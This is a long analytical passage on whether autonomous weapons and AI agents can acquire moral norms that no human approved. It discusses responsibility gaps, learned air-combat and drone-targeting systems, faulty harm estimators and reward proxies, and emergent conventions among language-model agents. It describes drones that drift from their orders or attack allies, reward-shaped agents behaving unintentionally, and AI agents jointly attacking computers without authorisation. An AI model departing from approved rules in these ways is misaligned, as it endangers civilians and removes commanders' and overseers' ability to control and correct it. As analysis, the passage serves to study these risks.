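Soldiers, however, learn their moral norms from parents, teachers and army lawyers. If a norm belonged only to whoever first wrote it, hardly anyone would have norms of their own. A soldier's norm against killing prisoners is his own because he can think about it, apply it where nobody told him to, and abandon it if he comes to believe it is wrong.

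The condition that no human wrote or approved the rule is essential on the functional reading, because the concern is that weapons will follow rules nobody sanctioned. On the moral-agency reading, the condition may not be needed, since a robot might make a human rule its own by accepting it for reasons, if it could also have rejected it.

A case the designers had not foreseen would be more revealing. Their list might ban attacks on prisoners but omit sailors from a sunken warship. If a robot refused to fire at the men in the water because they could no longer fight, it would have gone beyond the list. Bellaby would not accept this as a norm of the robot's own, since he counts extrapolation from trained examples as "highly complex and adaptive automation". He has a point if the robot has only noticed that drowning sailors resemble prisoners. It would be harder to dismiss a robot that used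 the men's inability to fight as a reason to criticise the original list.

### Who answers for what a robot does

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever be a moral agent. They usually discuss weapons that behave worse than people, but imagining one that behaves better is a better test of their theories.

Suppose a commander orders drones to attack anyone carrying a radio near the front line, because enemy spotters use radios to direct artillery. Over several months, one drone's rule changes so that it attacks people with radios only if they are also watching the army's positions, and it keeps following the new rule when the commander repeats the order. Nobody approved the change, but investigators later agree that the new rule is better, because most of the people carrying radios were farmers and medics.

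On the functional reading, this drone is just as far outside human policy as one that had started attacking people on bicycles. Nobody chose the change, and the commander could not have known it would be an improvement.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, would ask who is responsible for what the drone does. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners or a wish to frighten onlookers, and has made no targeting error. Sparrow argues that in a just war someone must be answerable for each death, because the least we owe our enemies is for someone to accept responsibility for killing them.

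Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, and the more a machine learns from experience, the less they can predict or control what it does. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander is a better candidate, since an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But Sparrow thinks that if the weapon really chooses its own targets, it becomes unfair to punish the commander for choices that the orders did not determine.

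The machine itself is the last candidate for responsibility. Sparrow argues that an agent can be morally responsible only if others could punish it, and that punishment must make it suffer. Docking a robot's wages or damaging its body would not be enough if it felt nothing. Its suffering would also have to matter enough that people who punished it and then found it innocent would feel they had seriously wronged it. He doubts that machines will ever meet this standard. If they did, sending them to war would no longer avoid the loss of soldiers, because the machines would themselves be soldiers whose deaths mattered.

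Sparrow compares the weapons he has in mind to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders do not fully control but who do not understand the morality of their actions well enough to be responsible for them. Such a weapon could have moral norms of its own on the functional reading but not on the moral-agency reading.

The drone that spares farmers creates less of a problem for Sparrow than one might expect, because when a weapon only narrows its orders, a human is still answerable for each death it causes. The commander ordered the drone to attack people carrying radios, and it kills no one else.

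But suppose the drone's norms also lead it to fire on an allied militia that has begun to shoot villagers. It saves the villagers, and many people would say it did the right thing. No human ordered or foresaw the attack, however, so by Sparrow's reasoning nobody can be held responsible for the militiamen's deaths. This is true even if the deaths were justified, because he requires that someone be responsible for enemies killed lawfully as well as for victims of war crimes. Better norms would reduce the number of wrongful deaths without closing the responsibility gap.

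Several philosophers deny that the responsibility gap exists or that it matters so much. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to allocate responsibility. Bellaby holds that each person involved can bear full responsibility, since blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided. He assigns a little blame to careful programmers and a great deal to the officers and politicians who chose to use the weapon.

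Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that responsibility is not the crucial moral question. According to The Gradient's account of their position, an army may use such weapons if they endanger non-combatants less than all-human armies would and if the risk is as low as technology allows. People accept similar standards for bridges, which can fail in an exceptional storm without anyone being to blame.

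Schulzke and Bellaby seem to have a stronger case than Sparrow allows when a weapon's rules change unpredictably. The people who send it into battle know, or should know, that its rules may change, and they can be responsible for taking that risk. Deploying it is more like releasing a dangerous animal than giving an order to kill. This would justify punishing them for recklessness, but perhaps not for murder. Sparrow could fairly reply that the families of the dead are asking who decided to kill their relatives.

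### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two objections that they think would apply to future weapons however good the technology became. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post that examines the first objection, summarises it as follows: a machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to a list of principles, nobody can, and so machines cannot exercise it.

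The claim that moral judgement resists such a list is an old one. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that, however carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. The step about machines is weaker. *Should we stop killer robots* points out that a machine-learning system can infer its own principles from large numbers of sample cases, so its programmers do not need to write them down. Since then, language models have learned to answer moral questions in roughly this way. This shows that a machine can produce moral verdicts without a hand-written code, though it does not prove that the machine exercises moral judgement.

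The second objection applies however the machine is programmed. Purves and his colleagues argue that people who fight in a war should act for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot. They compare autonomous weapons to a sociopath who follows the laws of war without being moved by moral considerations, and discuss a racist soldier who fights in a just war out of hatred. Many people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers, even if they shot only lawful targets.

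The drone that spares farmers might have changed its rule because shooting at people with radios used up ammunition and rarely stopped the artillery. In that case the improvement was a lucky result of pursuing a military objective, and the drone might start killing farmers again when ammunition became cheap. If it spared them because they were harmless, its restraint should last longer. A commander therefore has a practical reason to care why the drone spares farmers, whether or not its reasons make its conduct more admirable.

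*Should we stop killer robots* tests the objection by comparing a human soldier with a machine that has no moral reasons. The soldier judges soundly but works slowly, and chooses a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time, while the machine does so only 5 per cent of the time. It would be hard to tell the soldier's additional victims that they died at the hands of someone with better motives. Purves and his colleagues partly agree. They regard the lack of right reasons as a strong objection that other considerations can outweigh, for example if the machines were significantly better morally than human soldiers. On their view, an army might be justified in using the improved drone even though something about its use would still be wrong.

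*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both their arguments and Sparrow's, and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. This is a claim about whether armies may use the weapons. Even if it is correct, a weapon that acts for no moral reasons has no moral norms in the sense the moral-agency reading requires.

### Acting autonomously and having autonomy

Bellaby distinguishes a machine that acts autonomously from one that has autonomy. The first works without supervision but within limits that humans set, even if machine learning has put several layers between those humans and its decisions. The second could examine everything it had been given, including its ethical theory and the weight it places on human life, and could "disagree, rewrite, and recreate even the most basic of assumptions."

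He sees a difficulty in building the second kind, because a machine needs some further standard to judge its basic principles. If it cannot question that standard, it is not fully autonomous, but questioning it would require another standard, and so on without end. He argues that people have intuitions to start from, whereas someone has to program values into a machine.

This is a very demanding standard. People do not examine all their principles at once from a neutral position. They question one belief while relying on others, and later question some of those. Rawls called the process of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together "reflective equilibrium". Bellaby replies that this process depends on considerations people already have because they are human. But a machine trained on human writing would also start with many considerations, though it is unclear whether any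 of them would matter to it. If having to start from existing considerations rules out autonomy, then people are not autonomous either.

Bellaby's warning about what an autonomous weapon would do is more persuasive. An AI that valued every life equally would have no natural loyalty to the army that owned it, and might calculate that killing its owners would reduce overall harm. The drone that fires on an allied militia is already a step in this direction. The result was good in that case, but the same freedom would let the drone conclude that its own side's air base was the greatest threat to civilians. Bellaby concludes that a weapon with real autonomy would be too unreliable to be useful.

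### Moral norms without pain

The Gradient challenges Sparrow's link between responsibility and suffering. It argues that robots that work among people will need to learn from moral criticism, because people's behaviour is too varied for fixed rules. They would need what it calls "machine guilt", meaning the ability to represent that an action was wrong and how serious the wrong was, and then to change how they evaluate such actions. Human guilt is painful, but correcting the error does not require the pain. Arkin and colleagues have built a system that uses a rudimentary version of guilt, though The Gradient accepts that robots with the full ability are a long way off.

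On this account, a robot would be morally responsible only within the domain it was trained for, as AlphaGo is expert only at Go. It could deserve blame if it could do wrong, admit this to its critics and change. People could then disable or destroy it to express condemnation. This might not strictly be punishment, but it could serve many of the same purposes. Since the robot would feel no pain, sending it into battle would not raise the problem Sparrow saw in sending machines that could suffer.

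In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) find it plausible that robots will lack many of the mental capacities that people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. But empathy is not the same as feeling pain. A soldier who could not feel pain might still see that a prisoner was terrified and treat that as a reason not to shoot. The Gradient makes a good case that pain is unnecessary for this. It is less clear that machine guilt is enough, because much simpler systems also correct errors. A classifier changes when engineers label the attacks on ambulances as serious mistakes and retrain it, but nobody would say it feels guilt.

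Suppose the improved drone's commander sees that it has let people with radios escape and condemns it for disobedience. If machine guilt makes the drone change whenever the commander blames it, it will go back to killing farmers, and its norms will be the commander's. The designers could let it respond only to blame from military lawyers, but then its norms would be the lawyers'. To keep the better rule on its own, the drone would need to be able to judge that the blame was mistaken, and that ability would also let it dismiss blame it deserved.

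## Tactical learning in military robots and where it stops

Existing military systems learn from simple feedback, usually a count of errors or a score in a simulated fight. They can learn a lot this way, including manoeuvres that surprise experienced pilots, but this learning is tactical because they only get better at achieving a goal within rules of attack that humans have fixed. A normative change would alter what counts as a permitted target, an acceptable harm or a binding order. For example, a drone might change its rules because its commander condemned an attack, which would be learning from moral criticism. Tactical and normative learning are much harder to tell apart in a weapon that learns to estimate civilian harm than in an aircraft that learns to dodge missiles.

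### From training to a frozen model

A trained program's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. When a classifier learns from labelled photographs, as in the tank example, each error shifts its parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

Flying has no such labels, because nobody can write down the correct position of the stick at every instant. Instead, engineers let the program fly a simulated aircraft, since it will crash many times before it flies well. The simulator returns a reward, a number that might be positive when the program hits its opponent and negative when the opponent hits it. The program tries different actions, and training makes the ones that led to high rewards more likely. Engineers call this reinforcement learning and call a program that learns this way an agent.

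Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat*, describe the method behind an agent that Lockheed Martin built to fly a simulated F-16. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent receives the state of both aircraft and sets the throttle and control surfaces. It learns a "policy", a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each state. In the standard form of the problem, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

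r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ the reward after the one following it, and so on, while γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.9, a reward one second away would count for about half a per cent of an immediate one, and the agent would have little chance of learning to set up an attack. At 0.999 it would count for about 95 per cent. For tasks with a definite end, such as a dogfight, designers therefore choose values close to 1.

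"Policy" here means a way of flying and is unrelated to the policy loop, in which someone decides whom to attack. That decision is closer to the reward, which designers write before training. Training changes the agent's parameters but not the reward. An agent rewarded for shooting down red aircraft can keep getting better at it, and nothing in the process pushes it towards attacking blue ones.

Engineers then test the agent against opponents it did not meet in training, just as they test a classifier on new photographs. If it does well enough, they copy its parameters, but not the training program, into the weapon. The result is a frozen model, a system whose parameters do not change during use. A frozen model still reacts to events, so an aircraft that uses one will turn when its enemy turns. But given the same inputs, it will behave the same way on its hundredth mission as on its first.

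### Learned air combat

Pope and colleagues cite an earlier agent that used "genetic fuzzy trees" to beat a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons school in simulation. The best-known program of this kind is ALPHA, from 2016. Its rules resembled a pilot's rules of thumb, such as turning hard when an enemy is close behind, where "close" was a matter of degree. An evolutionary program generated many versions of the rules, kept the ones that won and combined them into new versions. ALPHA learned how to manoeuvre and when to shoot, but the simulation specified in advance who the enemy was.

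In 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited eight teams to build agents for simulated dogfights. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest, which DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. The laboratory also built opponents for the teams to train against, from a "zombie" that flew straight and level to an agent that learned by fighting frozen copies of its earlier versions, usually the more skilled ones. Once a version won often enough, the software added a frozen copy of it to the pool of opponents and began training the next version.

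In the August 2020 final, an agent from a small company, Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, mostly within moments, using very accurate head-on gun attacks. DeMay and colleagues note that the agents had an unrealistic advantage because the simulator gave them the opponent's exact position. A pilot in a real aircraft has to work this out from sensors and by looking over a shoulder.

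Lockheed Martin's agent had several specialised flying policies and a selector that switched between them as the fight changed. Its engineers trained the policies first, then kept their parameters fixed while training the selector. The selector made the agent's highest-level decisions, but only about how to fight. The organisers had chosen the opponent, the starting positions and the scoring method.

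According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the agents that won in simulation had not been trained in the rules that bind human pilots, including combat training rules, weapons engagement zones, and safety guidelines such as those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. DARPA and the Air Force had to add such limits before they let AI agents fly a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16.

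The X-62A first flew under the control of these agents in December 2022. In September 2023, it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, sometimes coming within 2,000 feet of it. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*) that the AI had taught itself in "billions" of simulations, and that the safety pilots never had to take control during the 21 missions before the dogfights. He would not say who won, because the results are secret. The public evidence shows that a learned agent could fly a fighter safely at close quarters, but it does not show whether the agent could beat a human in the air, as Heron's agent had in the simulator.

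Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports a DARPA video's claim that the aircraft never violated "human norms" for safe flight. Pilots already had these norms, and engineers had turned them into safety software, so an agent that kept within them had learned to fly skillfully within limits that people had set.

Later tests moved from dogfights to other tasks. In Have Remy, a project that ended with about six flights in the autumn of 2025, Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force Test Pilot School trained agents to evade missiles. According to the aviation magazine Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and ran them through simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that real conditions would fall within that range. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators. At least five then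 flew the X-62A, trying to evade simulated missiles until they escaped, were hit or exceeded the safety limits.

Most of the manoeuvres were familiar, but some were not. James Wang, a flight test engineer on board, recalled an agent that needed to turn left. A pilot would normally bank left and pull, but the agent banked right and pushed, which lifted the crew out of their seats in a long outside turn that ended in a dive. No one had taught it this manoeuvre, and a pilot might never have tried it. Still, the agent was dodging the missile as people had told it to, within the limits they had set, so the surprising manoeuvre was not a sign of independent goals.

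In April 2026, the Test Pilot School had an agent use live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft. Lockheed Martin, the developer, reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). In a parallel test, the school tried out stronger safety rules to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

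The newest programme uses ordinary F-16s with an added control kit. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown one, with a pilot on board who could take back control by flipping a switch. James Valpiani, who managed the programme, told Aerospace America that the agents would have to use the same sensors as human pilots, whereas DARPA's earlier agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information. He planned to move from dogfights to longer-range battles of four aircraft against four, in which agents would also have to assign targets and manage weapons. Assigning targets gives an agent more influence over who gets attacked than steering does, but if people have told it which four aircraft are the enemy, it still chooses only among targets they have identified.

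### Learned targeting in drones

Agents that learn to dogfight have flown only in tests, but drones with learned targeting are already used in combat in Ukraine. The public evidence about the drones is much poorer because it comes largely from the countries at war and the companies that supply them.

The Lancet is a Russian drone that carries a warhead and flies into its target. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* reports that Lancets have used smuggled Western parts for autonomous targeting, including Jetson modules, small computers made by the American company Nvidia that can run a trained image-recognition model on board. Such a model can pick out a vehicle on camera and keep the drone pointed at it during the last stage of flight, called terminal guidance, when jamming may have cut the operator's radio link.

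Russia claimed that by mid-2024 its Lancets were hitting their targets, such as self-propelled guns, radars and air-defence launchers, 77.7 per cent of the time. Even if the figure is accurate, it reflects the operators' skill as well as the quality of the steering and the recognition software, and it doesn't show how often the software rather than a person picked the target. In mid-January 2026, a Lancet destroyed a German-made anti-aircraft gun in the Kharkiv region, but reconnaissance drones had already found the gun and sent its coordinates before the Lancet arrived.

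The recognition model in such a drone learns what a self-propelled gun looks like from above, in smoke or partly covered by a net, but a person decides that self-propelled guns are targets. Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons match what their sensors detect against a profile set by their operators, rather than defining their own sets of targets. Sari expects them to do only this late stage of targeting for the foreseeable future, partly because a drone can carry far less computing power than a headquarters has. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, also treat preprogrammed target profiles as common to all autonomous weapons.

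This fits everything public about the Lancet, but it is an assumption about how weapons work, not a finding from inspecting them. We can also infer little from it about a profile that is itself a trained model, which retraining can change, as it did the ambulance classifier.

### Learning after a weapon enters service

Engineers distinguish offline learning, which ends before a system goes into use, from online learning, which continues afterwards. A weapon that learned online would still be running its training program in battle. A gun turret, for example, might compare where each shell landed with where it had aimed and gradually learn how far shells drift in the local wind. A more ambitious design might use the results of the weapon's attacks to adjust what it recognises as a target.

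As of October 2026, there seems to be no well-documented case of a fielded weapon that changes its own targeting parameters in combat. Armies and manufacturers have good reasons to keep such details secret, so the lack of public evidence is only moderately reassuring.

The Aegis Combat System, which defends warships, seems to learn through updates that people make between missions after analysing recorded data, rather than by retraining itself during an attack. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) states that the system "learns from every mission" and gets better at telling real threats from false alarms, which can sound as though it already learns in combat. But the company adds that this kind of learning used to take weeks or even months to process.

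In September 2026, Soldier Systems Daily published an announcement that the Swedish arms manufacturer Saab and the company NestAI would build defence systems "that keep improving after they are fielded", with electronic warfare as one use (Soldier Systems Daily, 2026). These systems are still only planned, and even a finished product could fit that description just because its makers sent it a new model every month. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* similarly calls for adaptability to be a design requirement for AI-enabled systems in the field, and gives updates to their machine-learning models as an example.

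Armies have reason to prefer frozen models, because a weapon that keeps learning in use is hard to test and an enemy could manipulate what it learns. If enemy soldiers repeatedly drove decoys past it without consequence, it might learn to ignore the real vehicles that came next. Even without such learning, Valpiani told Breaking Defense in 2024, there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

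A frozen model also keeps its faults. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems that operators cannot fix, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely settled once a system is in the field. A frozen model that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier will keep making that mistake, and the enemy can keep changing its camouflage. Both problems push armies to update their models quickly.

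Engineers can already update a flight agent within hours. After the X-62A's flights in December 2022, an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and soon fly the new version. Lockheed Martin's engineers worked the same way during Have Remy. The company's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes how they recreated the agents' behaviour in simulation, corrected it and sent updates to the aircraft. The agents did not learn in flight, and engineers chose each change.

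Suppose an army automates this cycle. Drones send back recordings every evening, a computer retrains the recognition model overnight, and by dawn the drones have a new version that has passed a standard set of tests. The army has then changed its targeting model thirty times in a month, even though each drone's model stays fixed during flight. If nobody checks which vehicles the model has started or stopped classifying as targets, the commander has little more control than over a drone that learns in flight. US Army soldiers need a new legal review if they substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, but someone first has to notice that a change is substantial.

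A model whose parameters are frozen can also change its behaviour if it has a memory. Language models, for instance, respond differently depending on the text they are given. If a weapon's planning software used such a model and saved notes after each mission for it to read, a note that "people near the bridge are usually hostile" could affect every later recommendation. Engineers who checked the parameters would find no change, so to keep the system fixed they would also have to freeze or inspect its notes.

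### Three ways to reach the same strike

A small calculation shows why it can be hard to tell what a weapon has learned. Suppose a weapon strikes only if

V·p − λ·c > 0

where V is the value of the target, p is the probability that the target is valid, c is the expected civilian harm, and λ is the weight that people have told the weapon to give that harm. This formula is an illustration and not a legal test. The law of war supplies no such numbers, and an attacker may not make up for doubt about who someone is by pointing out how valuable the target would be.

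Let V be 10, p be 0.6, c be 0.5 and λ be 15. The score is −1.5, so the weapon holds fire. Any one of three changes would make it strike.

| What changes | V·p | λ·c | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 | −1.5 | Holds fire |
| Better sensing raises p to 0.9 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 | +1.5 | Strikes |
| The weight λ falls to 10 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | +1 | Strikes |
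| A faulty estimator reports c as 0.3 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 | +1.5 | Strikes |

Better sensing is tactical learning. The weapon now identifies the vehicle as a rocket launcher with higher confidence, but it gives civilian harm the same weight as before.

Lowering λ is a normative change, because the weapon will then carry out attacks that were previously ruled out as too harmful. If a commander with the authority to lower λ orders it, this is an ordinary change to the rules of engagement. If training lowers λ without anyone's approval, the weapon's rule of attack has changed without a human decision, which is what the Skynet scenario requires.

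With the faulty estimator, λ is still 15, but the weapon's harm estimate is 0.3 when the real harm is 0.5. The effective weight on real harm therefore falls to 15 × 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 9. The people near the target are in the same danger as if the estimator were accurate and someone had cut λ to 9.

The strike looks the same from outside in all three cases, so it does not show which change occurred. Investigators can learn more by staging tests with targets that are certainly valid (p = 1) and varying the number of dummy civilians nearby. The original weapon strikes as long as c is below about 0.67. The weapon with better sensing has the same limit, so it is no more tolerant of civilian harm. With λ at 10, the limit rises to 1. If the faulty estimator always reports three-fifths of the real harm, the limit rises to about 1.11.

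However, a weapon with this faulty estimator strikes in exactly the same circumstances as one with an accurate estimator and a λ of 9, because fifteen times three-fifths of the harm is nine times the harm. No outward test can distinguish them, so investigators have to look inside the weapon or override one of its numbers. If they enter the true value of c by hand in the original case, the weapon with the faulty estimator returns to a score of −1.5 and holds fire, while the weapon with a λ of 9 still scores +1.5 and strikes.

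Investigators can do this only if the weapon calculates c and λ separately, and a neural network that goes straight from image to decision may not. The network's behaviour would still show how much civilian harm it tolerates, but the question of whether it underestimates the harm or gives it too little weight might have no answer.

### Faulty proxies

The estimator in the example could be wrong because of a damaged camera or, more troublingly, because of what it learned in training. Training improves whatever designers measure, which is often only a proxy for what they want.

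Designers of dogfighting agents know this problem well. An agent rewarded only at the end of a fight gets little guidance about which of its thousands of actions helped. Designers can add smaller rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping, but DeMay and colleagues warn that it tends to encourage behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game". For example, an agent that earned a point for each second it spent behind its opponent might learn to follow the opponent and never shoot. The laboratory preferred to start its agents on easier tasks and gradually increase the difficulty, which can avoid the need for extra rewards.

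A proxy can also fail by leaving something out. The early dogfight simulations had no penalty for breaking the aircraft, so an agent could win with turns that would have torn the wings off a real F-16. Engineers noticed this before the live flights because every pilot knows that wings can break. A missing penalty for harm that happens far away and leaves few records would be harder to notice.

Making λ a constant that only a commander can change would not be enough to protect civilians if engineers trained the rest of the weapon with a reward for each target destroyed. A lower estimate of c permits more strikes and earns more reward, so training would tend to push the estimate down, and λ would have less effect even though it stayed at 15. A better design would train the harm estimator separately, on records of the harm that past attacks caused, and give it no reward for permitting a strike.

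Those records can be misleading too. Suppose they consist of drone video taken ten minutes after each strike, which shows bodies in the street but not people under a collapsed roof. The estimator therefore learns that strikes on houses harm few people, and the weapon begins to strike more houses. Engineers add the new videos, which also show no victims, to the training data, and the estimator appears more accurate when measured against these records.

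This case is harder to classify than better sensing or a lower λ. The learning was meant to be tactical, since engineers wanted a better estimate of harm under the existing rule. But the weapon now attacks houses that the rule, properly applied, would have spared, even though no one decided that people in houses matter less and the weapon need not have formed any view about that.

An officer might order attacks on farmhouses because he believes they are usually empty. If he is horrified and stops when someone shows him the bodies, his mistake was about the facts. If he shrugs and carries on, his norms differ from the ones he was supposed to follow. For the weapon, the nearest equivalent to showing the bodies is entering the true value of c. If it then holds fire, the response is not remorse, but it shows that the estimate needs repair and the rule about harm does not.

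On the moral-agency reading, then, the faulty estimator has not given the weapon a moral norm of its own. The case that it has is stronger on the functional reading, which concerns the weapon's effective rules of attack. No human wrote or approved an effective weight of 9, and the fault persists from mission to mission because it is in the trained model. Repeating the order to give civilian harm a weight of 15 does not help, since the weapon already multiplies its faulty estimate by 15.

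Whether the change is also beyond human oversight depends on what people do after the strikes. If investigators visit the houses and find five dead for every three the weapon predicted, engineers can retrain or replace the estimator. If nobody visits, the weapon may go on killing people in their homes for years, and any officer who checks its settings will find that λ is still 15, as ordered.

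## Evidence that norms can arise among AI systems without a designer

A weapon with a faulty harm estimator drifts from its orders because of its own training. Machines can also adjust to one another and end up with rules that nobody wrote. Researchers have produced such rules among simulated agents and language models. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents joined in attacking a company's computers without authorisation from any human.

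### How a convention can form without anyone choosing it

Suppose drones hunt convoys in pairs, with a new partner each time and no radio contact. A pair can stop a convoy only if both drones attack the same end. If both attack the front vehicle, each scores 2 points, because the wreck blocks the road. If both attack the rear vehicle, each scores 1. If they attack different ends, the convoy escapes and neither scores.

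Call attacking the front A and attacking the rear B, and let x be the share of drones that use A. A drone using A finds a matching partner with probability x, so it averages 2x points, while a drone using B averages 1 − x. A therefore pays better when

2x > 1 − x, which means x > 1/3.

Drones that learn from their scores will move towards whichever choice scores higher. If 40 per cent of them start with A, A averages 0.8 points against 0.6 for B, and more drones switch to A until they all use it. If only 20 per cent start with A, A averages 0.4 points against 0.8 for B, and the fleet settles on B. Every drone then scores half of what it would if they all used A, but a drone that switched to A alone would almost never find a match.

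Engineers wrote the scores in this example, but nobody decided that the fleet should attack rear vehicles. The fleet settled on that because of its starting mix, which might have been an accident of training. The convention need not be moral. If medics usually travel at the back, a fleet that has settled on B will keep hitting them, and the scores don't penalize this.

Drones that never change their choice can overturn a convention. In a fleet that uses B, the others will switch if more than a third of all the drones stick to A. Moving a fleet from A to B would require more than two-thirds to stick to B, because A gives better results.

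### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models form conventions in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025. They set up groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model, and paired them at random. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own points and could see the results of its last five interactions, but had no information that it belonged to a group.

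With all four models tested, the whole group came to use the same letter. Three models did so by what the study calls population round 15, and the least advanced, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

All letters earned the same score, yet groups settled on some much more often than others. This was partly because agents had preferences from training. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on "A", which individual agents overwhelmingly picked before any interaction. Their agreement on "A" therefore owed little to their influence on each other.

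With only two letters to choose from, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 with no history picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically no preference, yet their groups leaned towards M. The researchers traced this to how agents react to mixed results. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next about 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the letters in that history, the agent chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small differences of this kind added up as agents met partners who already leaned towards M.

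Testing these agents one at a time, with empty memories, would have revealed no bias. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers also have to test groups of agents. A fleet of weapons that respond to one another would need group tests too, since tests of a single drone might not reveal which norms the fleet would adopt.

The researchers then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. Earlier experiments with people had put the tipping point at about 25 per cent of the group. Among the language models it ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. The 2 per cent figure comes from groups of 48, where one such agent was enough. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit these tipping points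 to impose a norm they chose.

Work from 2026 mostly supports the basic finding. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested agreed on a name quickly. One, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long. Giving each agent the names in a different order slowed agreement but did not prevent it. With Gemma-2, for example, the number of interactions rose from 130 to 250.

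Even the slowest of these groups, when it reached agreement, did so about twice as fast as the standard mathematical model of the game, which needs a median of 2,076 interactions. Copies of one language model share the same training, so they may partly agree before they interact. If so, the experiments overstate how readily agents with different training would form a convention.

The structure of the group may matter too. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) places 16 agents on fixed networks, where each interacts with only three neighbours, and treats both agreement and fragmentation as possible outcomes. The effect of the prompt's wording is less certain. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites a study in which rewording the prompt changed how strongly agents influenced one another but left the overall pattern similar.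 The Naming Games paper did not vary its own prompt because computing power was limited.

No human chose or approved the letter a group settles on, so it meets one of the conditions for a norm of the machines' own, although humans wrote the reward for matching. The other conditions are harder to meet. The convention lasts as long as the game goes on, but it exists only in the agents' short record of recent interactions. Their parameters never change, so deleting the record would delete the convention. No agent had orders to use a different letter, and the researchers could see every choice.

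### Rules that agents enforce

An enforced social norm, unlike a convention, depends on penalties. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied how agents might learn both to punish others and to avoid punishment. Their agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, with no language and no prior concept of rules or punishment. The agents saw part of a simulated field as raw pixels and could only move, turn or fire a "punishing beam".

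Eight agents at a time looked for berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries were poisonous, and 100 time steps after an agent ate one, the value of its later berries dropped to 1 point each. By then it had eaten many others, so it had little chance of working out which had caused the harm. Without rules, agents never learned to avoid pink berries.

In a second version, pink berries were taboo. Eating one marked the agent with a colour change that the others could see but it could not. An agent lost 20 points for firing the beam at an unmarked agent but gained 15 for firing at a marked one. The target lost 35 points either way. Agents first stopped hitting unmarked neighbours, then became better at catching marked ones, and finally avoided the pink berries.

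In a third version, the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry. Each punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points, since the attacker gained 15 and the target lost 35. But for part of the training, groups with both taboos scored higher than groups with only the taboo on poisonous berries. The extra violations gave agents more practice at punishing, so the others learned sooner to avoid taboo berries, including the poisonous ones.

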